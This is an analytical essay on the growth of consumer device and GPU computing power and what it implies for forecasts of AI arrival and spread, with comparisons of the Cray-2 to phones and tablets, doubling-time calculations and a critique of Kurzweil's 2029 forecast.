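# Growth of computing power in consumer devices, the spread of mobile technology, and what they imply for AI forecasts

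## What is measured, and why it bears on AI forecasts

Phones, laptops and the graphics cards in gaming computers have gained computing power at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades while remaining affordable to ordinary buyers. In *Expect exponential progress* (The Christian Science Monitor, April 2008), the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the phone of his day with the computer that everyone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shared in 1965. By his count, the phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing per dollar.

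A forecast of when advanced AI will be widely available depends on when it will exist and how long it will then take to spread, and these need different evidence. Some people argue that advanced AI will soon be widely available because AI runs on computing, and computing in consumer devices improved and spread fast. The argument has some merit, but it treats the two questions as one.

### Existence and spread

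Forecasters who estimate when advanced AI will arrive usually extrapolate the computing power that goes into AI systems and improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, built an interactive model that does this. With its default settings, the model gives a high chance by 2050 of transformative AI, meaning AI with dramatic effects on scientific progress and economic growth. Epoch AI adds that this output is not the all-things-considered view of the people who built the model. The relevant computing power is what the largest developers can buy, which depends on their budgets as well as their chips and changes very little when phones get faster.

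A claim about spread concerns how long an existing capability takes to reach everyone else. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes an unusually definite claim of this kind, that capabilities appearing in the most capable models of the moment are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". Epoch AI based this on a comparison in which models running on a single top gaming card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months.

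Someone can be right about when advanced AI will arrive and wrong about how quickly it will spread, or the reverse. It might arrive in 2040 and spread within six months, or arrive next year and stay inside a few companies for a decade.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more performance from the same investment in computing. Through the "access effect", more developers can afford a given level of performance. Through the "performance effect", each developer can reach a higher level than before. In the paper's illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with some capability, and by the time a developer with a moderate budget can do the same, the large investor is well past it. The same progress therefore brings existing capabilities within reach of small buyers and moves the frontier further from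 them. In a forecast that everyone will soon have "advanced AI", the term needs to be defined as either a fixed capability, such as whatever the best model of October 2026 can do, or the best AI available at the time. Cheaper computing is a reason to expect the fixed capability to spread, but not to expect everyone to have the best AI.

### Four dates and three meanings of "widely available"

How long a capability took to spread depends on which dates one subtracts. Four of them matter for AI:

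- the date when a developer first demonstrates the capability
- the date when the developer offers it to the general public
- the date when people can run it on a consumer device, without an online service
- the date when most people use it

The release lag is the time between demonstration and public release. The adoption lag runs from general availability to use by a stated share of people. Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends. The local lag runs from a frontier model's release to when a model on a stated class of device, such as a laptop, matches it. After public release, widespread adoption and local use can come in either order. Millions of people may use a service years before any device they own could run it.

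Whether a device can run a model depends heavily on the model's parameters, the often billions of numbers that training adjusts and the device must keep in memory. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but if the developer keeps them private, people can't run the model on their own devices, however powerful those are. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, so a model stored at 4 bits takes up roughly a quarter of the memory it needs at 16. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) describes the usual method, in which each parameter becomes a small integer and a group of neighbouring parameters shares a scale and an offset that recover the approximate original values. Researchers judge whether one model matches another by comparing their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Epoch AI warns that small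 open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the scores suggest.

"Widely available" can mean that anyone can use the capability as an online service, that anyone can run it on a device they own, or that most people do use it. The power of consumer devices bears directly only on running it on one's own device. When someone opens a chatbot on a phone, the model runs in a data centre; the phone sends text and displays the reply, which takes almost no computing. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted that chips would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", and a phone with a chatbot app is such a terminal. Better chips also make the online service cheaper to provide, but those chips belong to the operator. Whether most people use the capability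 also depends on price, habit and need.

### From transistor counts to speed

The usual unit of computing speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications a processor can perform each second on numbers with a fractional part. The count depends on the number format, so two FLOP/s figures are comparable only if they refer to the same format. According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), the standard 32-bit format represents numbers to about seven decimal places, and newer graphics processors (GPUs) often support faster, less precise formats.

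Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing cost, though people often quote it as though it were about speed. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extrapolated it to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, according to *1965*, a Computer History Museum page on the law's history. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not necessarily make a given program run twice as fast, and a program may not become twice as useful when its speed doubles.

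For a long time, smaller transistors also made processors faster. Moore had noted that a shrunken circuit can run faster at the same power per unit of area. As Sutter (2004) describes in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, the clock speed of ordinary processors climbed from 500 megahertz to 1 gigahertz to 2, and old programs sped up without anyone rewriting them. He also observes that software tends to use up the extra speed, so users noticed less of the gain than the rise in clock speed implied. Around the beginning of 2003, growth in clock speed slowed sharply. On the earlier trend, Intel would have been selling 10-gigahertz chips by early 2005, but it had reached only 3.4 gigahertz and abandoned its plans for 4. Sutter blames heat, power consumption and leaking current.

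Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Only software that divides its work among the cores benefits, and coordination uses up some of the gain, so two 3-gigahertz cores are not equivalent to one 6-gigahertz processor. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) similarly concluded that single-processor performance had stopped growing exponentially early in the century and was improving modestly, if at all. This slowdown largely spared AI, because running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, work that splits easily among the thousands of small units in a graphics card. This is one reason a forecast about AI should start from graphics cards and similar chips, not from the speed of ordinary programs.

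### Heat as the limit on phones

The same physical problem is more severe in a phone, which has to shed its heat through a thin case. A phone's sustained speed equals the heat it can shed, in watts, times the operations it performs per joule. Engineers can do little to raise the wattage of a handheld device, so most of the improvement has to come from energy efficiency.

Measurements on recent phones show how tight the limit is. Geyko and colleagues trained a small language model on an iPhone 17 Pro for hours at a time. The phone drew about 4 watts above its idle level, and its speed fell from 166 tokens (word pieces) per second to between 83 and 89, with half of the loss in about the first six minutes. Every schedule that included pauses for cooling completed less work per hour than continuous training. Training is heavier work than answering questions, but *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli,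 Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop when an iPhone 16 Pro wrote one long answer after another with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. It started at about 40 tokens per second and settled near 24. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost only about 15% of its speed, in a configuration that the researchers chose to keep it cool. They tested one unit of each phone, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, phones clearly cannot sustain their peak speed for long, although someone who asks an occasional short question may never notice.

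Gains in energy efficiency have slowed. Koomey (2017) reports in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month* that computations per kilowatt-hour at peak output doubled every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to about 2000, and every 2.6 years after that. Until then, chipmakers had lowered the voltage with each generation, which kept power use down as clock speeds rose (Dennard scaling). Eventually they could not lower the voltage any further.

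### How long a gap takes to close

The natural measure for a buyer is price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for processors common in AI research, though Epoch AI suspects the difference is partly due to laboratories buying better cards. It was 2.95 years for the best-value card of each month. Earlier estimates by other researchers ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

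Performance per dollar has improved faster lately for data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that it doubled every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3) for the AI chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Few of these chips will ever be used in home computers, so the 1.7-year figure is a doubtful guide to progress in consumer devices.

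All these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets. Our World in Data notes that its series, built on Epoch AI's data, also leaves out speedups from better software and running costs such as electricity.

A doubling time converts directly into a waiting time. If performance doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Suppose that a task needs R times the performance that a device offers today. Setting the growth factor equal to R and solving for t gives

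$$t = T \times \log_2 R$$

Take a device that falls short by a factor of 1,000. Ten doublings make 1,024, so log₂(1,000) is just under 10, and with T = 2.5 years the wait is about 25 years. Other doubling times give quite different answers:

| Doubling time T | Where it comes from | Wait for R = 100 | Wait for R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | fastest of the earlier estimates | 10 years | 15 years |
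| 1.7 years | data-centre AI chips, 2023–2025 | 11 years | 17 years |
| 2.07 years | graphics processors common in AI research | 14 years | 21 years |
| 2.46 years | all 470 graphics processors | 16 years | 25 years |
| 2.95 years | best-value card of each month | 20 years | 29 years |
| 4.4 years | slowest of the earlier estimates | 29 years | 44 years |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, T, but grows only with the logarithm of the gap, R. If T is 2.5 years, misjudging the gap by a factor of ten changes the wait by about 8 years. Using the slowest doubling time in the table instead of the fastest almost triples the wait. Epoch AI considers doubling times below 2 years or above 3 implausible for its graphics-card data, which would narrow the wait for a factor of 1,000 to between 20 and 30 years. For a phone under sustained load, energy efficiency may be a better guide. A thousandfold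 gain in efficiency took 16 years at Koomey's older rate and takes 26 at the later one.

The formula also gives the doubling time when the gap and the time it took to close are known, so comparing a phone with an old supercomputer such as the Cray-2 can give a growth rate.

All of this assumes that the task's requirement stays put, and for AI it does not. If each new frontier model needs more computing than the last, and the requirement doubles faster than the device improves, the device never catches up with the frontier at all. For a fixed capability the requirement moves the other way, since better methods achieve the same result with less computing. If they halve the requirement every A years, the wait becomes

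$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/T + 1/A}$$

With A equal to T at 2.5 years, the 25-year wait shrinks to about 12.

If speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a gaming card bought one year later is only about 1.3 times as fast for the same price. So if frontier capabilities reach a gaming card within a year, as claimed, most of the gain must come from smaller models that do more with the same hardware, unless the best models of a year earlier needed barely more than a gaming card. The long record of improving phones and graphics cards is therefore weak evidence for spread within a year. A forecast that short depends mainly on how fast developers keep shrinking the models.

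## From the Cray-2 to the iPhone

The Cray-2 was the fastest computer in the world when Cray Research began selling it in 1985. It had four processors with a clock cycle of 4.1 nanoseconds, and each could complete one addition and one multiplication per cycle, or 488 million operations per second. All four together could complete 1.95 billion. Popular articles usually round this to 1.9 gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second) and compare it with the figure for a recent phone, much as Kurzweil compared phones with a mainframe. The phone is 1,000 times faster in some of these articles and 5,000 times faster in others. But in 2021 tests, an ordinary phone's main processor was between about 20 and 30 times faster than the Cray-2.

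The price usually given for the Cray-2 is also uncertain. Fortune (2016) put it at $32 million, a figure from the firm WebpageFX, and added that the money would buy 957 new cars. That is about $33,500 a car, which is what a new car cost in 2016. The $32 million may therefore already be adjusted for inflation, in which case a buyer in 1985 paid roughly $14 million.

### When a tablet caught up

A computer's peak speed is calculated from its specification. Researchers have long measured how fast computers actually run with LINPACK, a program that solves a set of n linear equations in n unknowns. Solving the set counts as 2n³/3 + 2n² operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the speed. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* explains that the answer has to pass an accuracy test, which in practice requires 64-bit arithmetic.

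Jack Dongarra, the University of Tennessee computer scientist behind the benchmark, published results for about a hundred computers in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993). He gave three speeds for the four-processor Cray-2. It ran at 62 million operations per second when solving 100 equations with a program that nobody was allowed to alter, and at 1,406 million when solving 1,000 equations with a program tuned by hand. Its theoretical peak was 1,951 million. The highest figure is 31 times the lowest, so a comparison with a phone means little unless the reader knows which figure it uses.

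Dongarra's group ran LINPACK on Apple's iPad 2 in 2011. According to insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011), they had so far tested only one of its two processor cores, and Dongarra estimated that both together would reach 1.5 to 1.65 billion operations per second. That is slightly above the Cray-2's tuned result and would have kept the tablet on the list of the world's fastest supercomputers through 1994. The University of Tennessee likewise described the iPad 2 as a match for a four-processor Cray-2. The eight-processor version in Dongarra's tables was faster than the iPad 2 estimate, with a tuned result of 2.171 billion operations per second.

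Roy Longbottom, who ran acceptance tests on early Cray-1 supercomputers for the British government, reports results for phones and other tablets in *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*. He used the small 100-equation problem in 64-bit arithmetic on a single core. In his 2012 results, two tablet processors of the same design and clock speed reached 11 million and 101 million operations per second. The second figure is higher than the Cray-2's 62 million. A mid-priced phone from 2021 reached 1,986 million.

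| What counts as a match | Cray-2, billion operations per second | Earliest match in these tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK, tuned program | 1.41 | iPad 2, 2011 (estimated) | 26 years |
| LINPACK, 100 equations, unaltered program | 0.062 | Android tablet, 2012 | 27 years at most |
| 64-bit theoretical peak | 1.95 | probably iPad 2, 2011; at the latest a 2015 device | 26 to 30 years |

The last row is partly inferred. The Cray-2's tuned program ran at 72% of the machine's peak. If the iPad 2 did about as well, its peak was a little over 2 billion operations per second. If it did not, Longbottom also lists a 2015 device whose processor ran the unaltered program at 1,023 million operations per second on one core, and two such cores are enough to pass the Cray-2.

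Switching the device to 32-bit arithmetic moves these dates by one doubling, or perhaps two years. On a laptop that Longbottom tested in both formats, 32-bit operations ran twice as fast as 64-bit ones. Using graphics or AI units would move the dates more, since they have many more arithmetic circuits than the main processor.

The match also gives a growth rate for price-performance. The iPad 2 cost $499. If the Cray-2 cost $32 million in 2016 money, the price of its speed fell by a factor of about 60,000 in 26 years, halving every 1.6 years. If the $32 million was in 1985 money, the halving time is 1.5 years. Either is much faster than the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for graphics processors. I would not put much weight on the difference, because a supercomputer maker has to recover its design costs from a few dozen buyers, while a tablet maker can spread them over millions.

 

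### How the measured answer shifts

Sources also differ on the supercomputer's speed. The blog post *Comparing an iPhone to the "first" supercomputer* (2016) lists 180 million operations per second for an iPhone 6 Plus and 3.4 million for the Cray-1, the Cray-2's predecessor. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* gives 14 million for a Cray-1 in 1977, and Longbottom uses 27 million. The phone is therefore about 53, 13 or 7 times as fast, depending on which Cray-1 figure is used. Later compilers probably account for much of the variation in those figures.

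Software also distorts phone results. Walking Randomly's *New Android Benchmark* reports 85 million operations per second for a Samsung Galaxy S2 in a LINPACK app, but the app's developers warned that the test mostly reflects Android's virtual machine, the layer of software that ran apps at the time. The iPhone 6 Plus scored 180 million, about a ninth of Dongarra's estimate for the iPad 2, even though the phone came out three years after the tablet. This is most likely because the iPhone test used small, untuned problems and the iPad test did not.

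### Where "11 teraflops" comes from

Adobe's *Fast-forward* (2022) credits the iPhone 12 with 11 teraflops, or 11 trillion floating-point operations per second, and concludes that it is about 5,000 times as fast as the Cray-2. In its announcement of the phone, Apple (2020) gives the figure of 11 trillion only for the Neural Engine, a part of the chip that runs neural networks. Apple also writes "operations" rather than "floating-point operations" and does not state the number format.

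Speed figures for chips of this kind usually count operations on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles, so a designer can fit dozens of 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 64-bit multiplier. Neural networks work despite the larger rounding errors, but results with such errors would fail LINPACK's accuracy test and would have been too inaccurate for many of the simulations that people bought a Cray-2 to run.

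Articles about later phones avoid the Neural Engine but still mix number formats. BGR's *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?* puts the iPhone 17 at 2,073 gigaflops, an estimate from the site NanoReview, and calls it 1,091 times as powerful as the Cray-2. BGR does not name the format, but a figure that large suggests 32-bit operations on the graphics unit. LoveMyTool's *Your Smartphone vs. a 1985 Supercomputer* (2026) openly compares a phone's 32-bit figure with the Cray-2's 64-bit one to get its thousandfold gain. Hackaday's writer instead understated the gain by reading 2,073 gigaflops as slightly more than the Cray-2's 1.9, and readers corrected him in the comments.

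| Phone and measure | Phone, billion operations per second | Cray-2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 12 (2020), Neural Engine, format not stated | 11,000 | 1.95 (64-bit peak) | 5,600 |
| iPhone 17 (2025), estimated peak, probably graphics unit at 32 bits | 2,073 | 1.95 (64-bit peak) | 1,060 |
| Mid-priced phone (2021), all processor cores, measured at 32 bits | 36 | 1.95 (64-bit peak) | 18 |
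| Same phone, one core, LINPACK at 64 bits | 1.99 | 0.062 (same test) | 32 |

Only the last row compares the two machines on the same test in the same number format. Even that test leaves out most of the phone's computing power, because it runs on one core and doesn't use the graphics unit. A multiple of 1,000 is reasonable for work that suits a graphics unit and needs only 32 bits, but it is wrong for running the Cray-2's old programs unchanged.

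The difference in memory is much smaller than any of these. A former Cray employee, commenting on the Hackaday article, quoted the Cray-2's technical description: 128 memory banks of two million 64-bit words each, or about 2 gigabytes, with a total bandwidth of 64 gigabits (8 gigabytes) per second. The iPhone 12 has 4 gigabytes of memory, twice as much. The commenter argued that Cray's customers were paying largely for the memory system, which kept the processors supplied with data, and suspected that a few applications might still run about as well on the Cray-2 as on a phone's processor.

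### The same test with ASCI Red

The lag of about 26 years would be useful for forecasting if it were constant. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can be used to test this. In 1997 it became the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second on LINPACK.

By the most generous measure, phones caught up with ASCI Red in 2018, a lag of 21 years. Apple released the iPhone XS that year, and Android Authority lists the AI unit of its A12 chip at 5 trillion operations per second. By estimated graphics speed, phones passed ASCI Red no later than 2025, with the iPhone 17, a lag of at most 28 years.

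Phones take longer to match supercomputers in 64-bit arithmetic. Longbottom's 2021 phone reached about 36 billion 32-bit operations per second using all its cores. If it ran at half that speed in 64 bits, as his laptop did, it fell short of ASCI Red's record from 24 years earlier by a factor of about 56, or 5.8 doublings. With a doubling time between 1.6 and 2.5 years, a mid-priced phone would match ASCI Red between 2030 and 2036. An expensive phone should do so some years sooner, but the lag still looks like 30 years or more, rather than 26.

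A lengthening lag is what one should expect, because supercomputers improved faster than phones. MathWorks traces the top LINPACK speed from 14 million operations per second in 1977 to almost 34 quadrillion on China's Tianhe-2 in 2013, which works out at a doubling every 14 months. Part of that came from buying more processors and spending more on electricity, and a phone can do neither. If the fastest machines double in speed every S years and consumer devices every P years, then a supercomputer built one year later takes P/S years longer to match, and the lag grows by

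$$\frac{P}{S} - 1$$

years for each year that passes. With S at 1.15 years and P at 2.5, the lag grows by about 1.2 years per year. With P at 1.6, it grows by 0.4. It stays constant only if both improve at the same rate.

### What grew fastest inside the phone

A phone's parts have improved at very different rates. Apple does not publish its phones' memory sizes, so the table gives commonly reported figures. The benchmark is Geekbench, which times a mix of everyday tasks on the main processor. The scores come from one user's uploads, so small differences between them mean little.

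| iPhone | Year | Memory | AI unit, trillion operations per second | Geekbench, one core / all cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | 2007 | 128 megabytes | none | – |
| iPhone XS | 2018 | 4 gigabytes | 5 | – |
| iPhone 11 | 2019 | 4 gigabytes | 6 | – |
| iPhone 12 mini | 2020 | 4 gigabytes | 11 | 2,064 / 4,841 |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max | 2023 | 8 gigabytes | – | 2,866 / 7,138 |
| iPhone 17 | 2025 | 8 gigabytes | – | – |

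Between 2018 and 2020, the AI unit's speed more than doubled while memory did not change. From 2007 to 2025, memory grew 64-fold, doubling every three years. The main processor has improved even more slowly in recent years. Its single-core score rose 39% from 2020 to 2023, a pace that doubles it in about six years.

The gains from the iPhone 11 to the iPhone 12, released a year later, were similarly uneven. Android Authority puts them at 83% for the AI unit, about 16% for the main processor and just over 8% for the graphics unit. A headline multiple based on the AI unit therefore describes only the part that improved most.

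Early phone processors had improved much faster. The iPad 2 was about ten times as fast on LINPACK as the first iPad, released a year before, a gain that insideHPC attributes to changes in the processor's design. In *iPhone Geekbench scores by CPU*, the programmer Marco Arment (2014) pointed to the small improvement in that year's chip and suggested that phones might be stalling as desktop computers had. Phones kept getting faster after that, but at a slower rate.

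Smaller transistors made most of the growth possible. The iPhone 12's A14 chip was the first in a phone to use a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, and WikiChip lists it as having 11.8 billion transistors. Apple used some of them for more cores. The A14 has two fast cores that run at up to 3.1 gigahertz and four efficient ones that run at up to 1.8. The Cray-2's cycle time corresponds to 0.24 gigahertz, so clock speed accounts for a factor of about 13, and any further speedup has to come from doing more operations in each cycle. The most efficient way to do that is with specialised units such as the Neural Engine, which repeat one simple kind of arithmetic many times.

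Heat and battery life limit how much of its computing power a phone can use. When the first iPad launched, Datamation reported that Apple ran the iPhone's processor below its maximum speed to limit heat and save power. BGR reports that the Cray-2 consumed 150 to 200 kilowatts, compared with 40 watts for an iPhone 17, but 40 watts is the phone's charging power. Recent iPhones draw closer to 4 watts under sustained load.

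Energy efficiency also helps explain why handheld devices matched the Cray-2 when they did. At the rates Koomey found, computations per kilowatt-hour rose about 12,000-fold between 1985 and 2011. That would cut the Cray-2's power consumption to 12 to 16 watts, not far above what a tablet can sustain. In 2001 the same speed would have taken around 200 watts, which is reasonable for a desktop computer but far too much for a handheld device.

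### Using the lag for AI models

The Cray-2 comparison is a fair guide for forecasting when a device will be able to run a particular existing model, unchanged, at a particular speed. That date depends more on the growth of the scarcest resource than on the growth of the fastest-improving one. An AI unit with 5,600 times the Cray-2's nominal speed is little help if the model does not fit in memory. At the pace of 2007 to 2025, phone memory would take 18 years to grow enough to fit a model that needs 64 times what a phone has now.

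The LINPACK benchmark uses a fixed workload, so the iPad 2 could match the Cray-2 only through better hardware. AI developers also shrink their models, so the 26-year lag between the two machines does not apply to AI.

Supercomputers had also become much faster by the time the iPad 2 matched the Cray-2 in 2011. In 2013, Tianhe-2 ran LINPACK about 24 million times as fast as either machine.

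## Kurzweil's forecast from the price of computing

Ray Kurzweil based a forecast of human-level AI on a similar comparison, between the mainframe he used as a student and a modern phone. Since 1999, he has predicted that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. His forecast is probably the best-known attempt to use the price of computing to predict when advanced AI will arrive, and the dates for much of what it predicted have now passed.

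His 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor, which carries his byline, contains only the first half of the argument. He gave the rest a year later in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). In outline:

1. The phone of 2008 delivered a billion times as much computing per dollar as the IBM 7094, the mainframe that everyone at MIT shared in the 1960s.
2. This gain belongs to an exponential trend that is older than the microchip. It began with electromechanical calculators and continued through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with a new technology taking over whenever the old one reached its limits. Within 25 years a dollar will buy another billion times as much.
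3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A $1,000 machine will be that fast by 2019.
4. By 2029, researchers will understand the brain well enough to reproduce its methods in software. Computers will be more than fast enough by then, and will match human intelligence in its full flexibility.

### The trend up to 2008

Kurzweil's account of the past is roughly right. A billionfold gain between 1965 and 2008 is about 30 doublings, or one every 1.4 years. The iPad 2's match with the Cray-2 implies nearly the same rate. His prices are imprecise, though. He put the mainframe at $11 million in 2008 dollars in the article and at "tens of millions" in the interview. He called the phone a million times cheaper, or $11, which is too low for a phone but reasonable for its processor.

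Other researchers find long-run exponential growth too. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on when AI might reach human level, compares several studies. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold every five years. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years when they counted instructions and every 7.7 years when they counted floating-point operations. Several of these studies use the same data, which the roboticist Hans Moravec collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

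A billionfold gain in 25 years requires a doubling time of ten months, far shorter than the 1.4 years Kurzweil had just described. His forecast therefore depends on growth speeding up, which he expected. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

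He also offered a mechanism. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing people buy, since they use it to design better computers:

$$V = aW, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = bNV$$

If N is constant, V grows exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, as $e^{kt}$, the solution is

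$$V = V_0 \exp\left[\frac{ab}{k}\left(e^{kt} - 1\right)\right]$$

The formula Kurzweil fitted to the machines he studied is an exponential inside an exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. It gives a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023.

Nordhaus's data show a less regular history. He found no improvement before 1940, growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and growth of about 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote in 2001. Kurzweil therefore extrapolated from the end of an unusually fast period and treated its pace as a stage in a steady acceleration.

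### Graphics cards since 2008

Graphics cards are a good test of the forecast because they were the hardware people could buy that was most likely to keep to Kurzweil's trend. AI Impacts (2017) found that they delivered computing substantially more cheaply than ordinary processors, cloud services or supercomputers.

AI Impacts estimated that the price of the cheapest computing fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years from about 2011 to 2017, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. The newer estimate rests on peak speeds and launch prices listed on Wikipedia, and on old versions of a PassMark web page that ranked graphics cards by value for money. The PassMark data showed a tenfold gain in 12 years. AI Impacts saw no slowdown within the 2011 to 2017 period, and the older trend uses somewhat different measures, so part of the contrast may not be real.

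Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72) implies faster growth. The table extends each rate over the 18 years from 2008 to 2026.

| Rate | Basis | Gain over 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 10 months | Kurzweil's forecast | 3,000,000-fold |
| Tenfold every 4 years | AI Impacts, 25 years to 2015 | 32,000-fold |
| Doubling every 1.7 years | Epoch AI, data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | 1,500-fold |
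| Doubling every 2.46 years | Epoch AI, all 470 cards, 2006–2021 | 160-fold |
| Tenfold every 10 to 16 years | AI Impacts, cheapest cards, 2011–2017 | 13- to 63-fold |

Measured by Epoch AI's trend for all cards, hardware has fallen short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of about 19,000. The forecast required growth to speed up, but it slowed. Even if growth had kept the pace of the decades before 2015, hardware would have been about 100 times short.

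### Why the estimates differ

The estimated trend depends on which cards are included. A trend through all 470 cards describes the typical product. For the best-value card of each month, Epoch AI found a tenfold gain every 9.8 years, just outside the range AI Impacts gives for the cheapest hardware. Our World in Data counts only the processors that developers used to train major AI models.

Estimates also depend on whether they use manufacturers' launch prices or the prices shops actually charge. In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), launch prices between 2011 and 2019 imply a tenfold gain in 32-bit speed per dollar every 13.5 years, while 38,138 observations of shop prices imply one every 17 years. Cryptocurrency miners drove prices up in 2017, but they explain little of the difference, because the trend up to the end of 2016 is nearly as slow, at 16 years. The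 rise in component prices in 2026 is another reason to distrust launch prices.

The number format makes a larger difference. Using shop prices, AI Impacts estimated that a tenfold gain took 17 years in 32-bit arithmetic and 10 years in 16-bit. It took only about 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Neural networks rely largely on this operation, so manufacturers began adding circuits dedicated to it. AI Impacts suspects that growth was fast partly because designers were moving chip area to this operation from other kinds of arithmetic. They can't keep doing that indefinitely. Epoch AI used 91 cards with 16-bit figures and found a doubling time of 2.30 years, not significantly different from the 32-bit trend. It attributes AI Impacts' faster figure to a method that left only nine data points.

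Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600 in 2023, shows how much speed low precision can add. According to a commenter on the blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), its general-purpose circuits perform about 82 trillion operations per second. Its dedicated circuits for neural networks reach 330 trillion at 16 bits and 661 trillion at 8 bits. If half of a network's parameters are zeros in a suitable pattern, the card can skip them, which raises the nominal speed to 1,321 trillion. The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, and multiplying the 160-fold trend by 16 gives a gain of about 2,600-fold since 2008, still more than 1,000 times short of the forecast.

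Kurzweil expected something like this in his 2001 essay, where he assumed that neural network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. He was right about the direction. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* likewise treats the gains from special number formats and circuits as additional to growth in 16-bit speed.

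### Epoch AI's newest figures

Epoch AI's latest study adjusts for number formats by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A trillion 8-bit operations therefore count as much as half a trillion 16-bit ones. By this measure, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, which fits growth of about 49% a year. Epoch AI (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

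Epoch AI had earlier estimated that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, doubling every 2.6 years. For that estimate, it divided the cost of an eight-chip server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry. The new estimate uses the price of the chip alone, adjusts for inflation with consumer prices, and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

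The faster rate does hold over a longer period for at least one pair of chips. Nvidia's GB300, first delivered in 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the P100, launched in 2016, and costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a doubling every 1.7 years.

These data also allow a rough test of Kurzweil's mechanism, in which growing spending makes computers improve faster. According to totals calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, whereas doubling every ten months would have raised it nearly tenfold. So far the spending has mostly bought more chips, though some of its effect may still be to come because chip designs take years to reach the market.

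### The case for an accelerating trend

Kurzweil's defenders reply that a doubling time measured over 15 years captures only one technology. In his account, progress within each technology follows an S-curve, but progress across successive technologies keeps accelerating. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes this case using AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card that performed 21.4 trillion operations per second for $270 in 2023. The post places the card on Kurzweil's curve. If the curve continued, computing would be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times cheaper under an ordinary exponential.

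The plot is too coarse to support that claim. It covers more than a century and about 20 powers of ten, so a point 100 times too low still looks close to the line. The RX 7600 delivers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁶ for the same year, more than 100 times as much.

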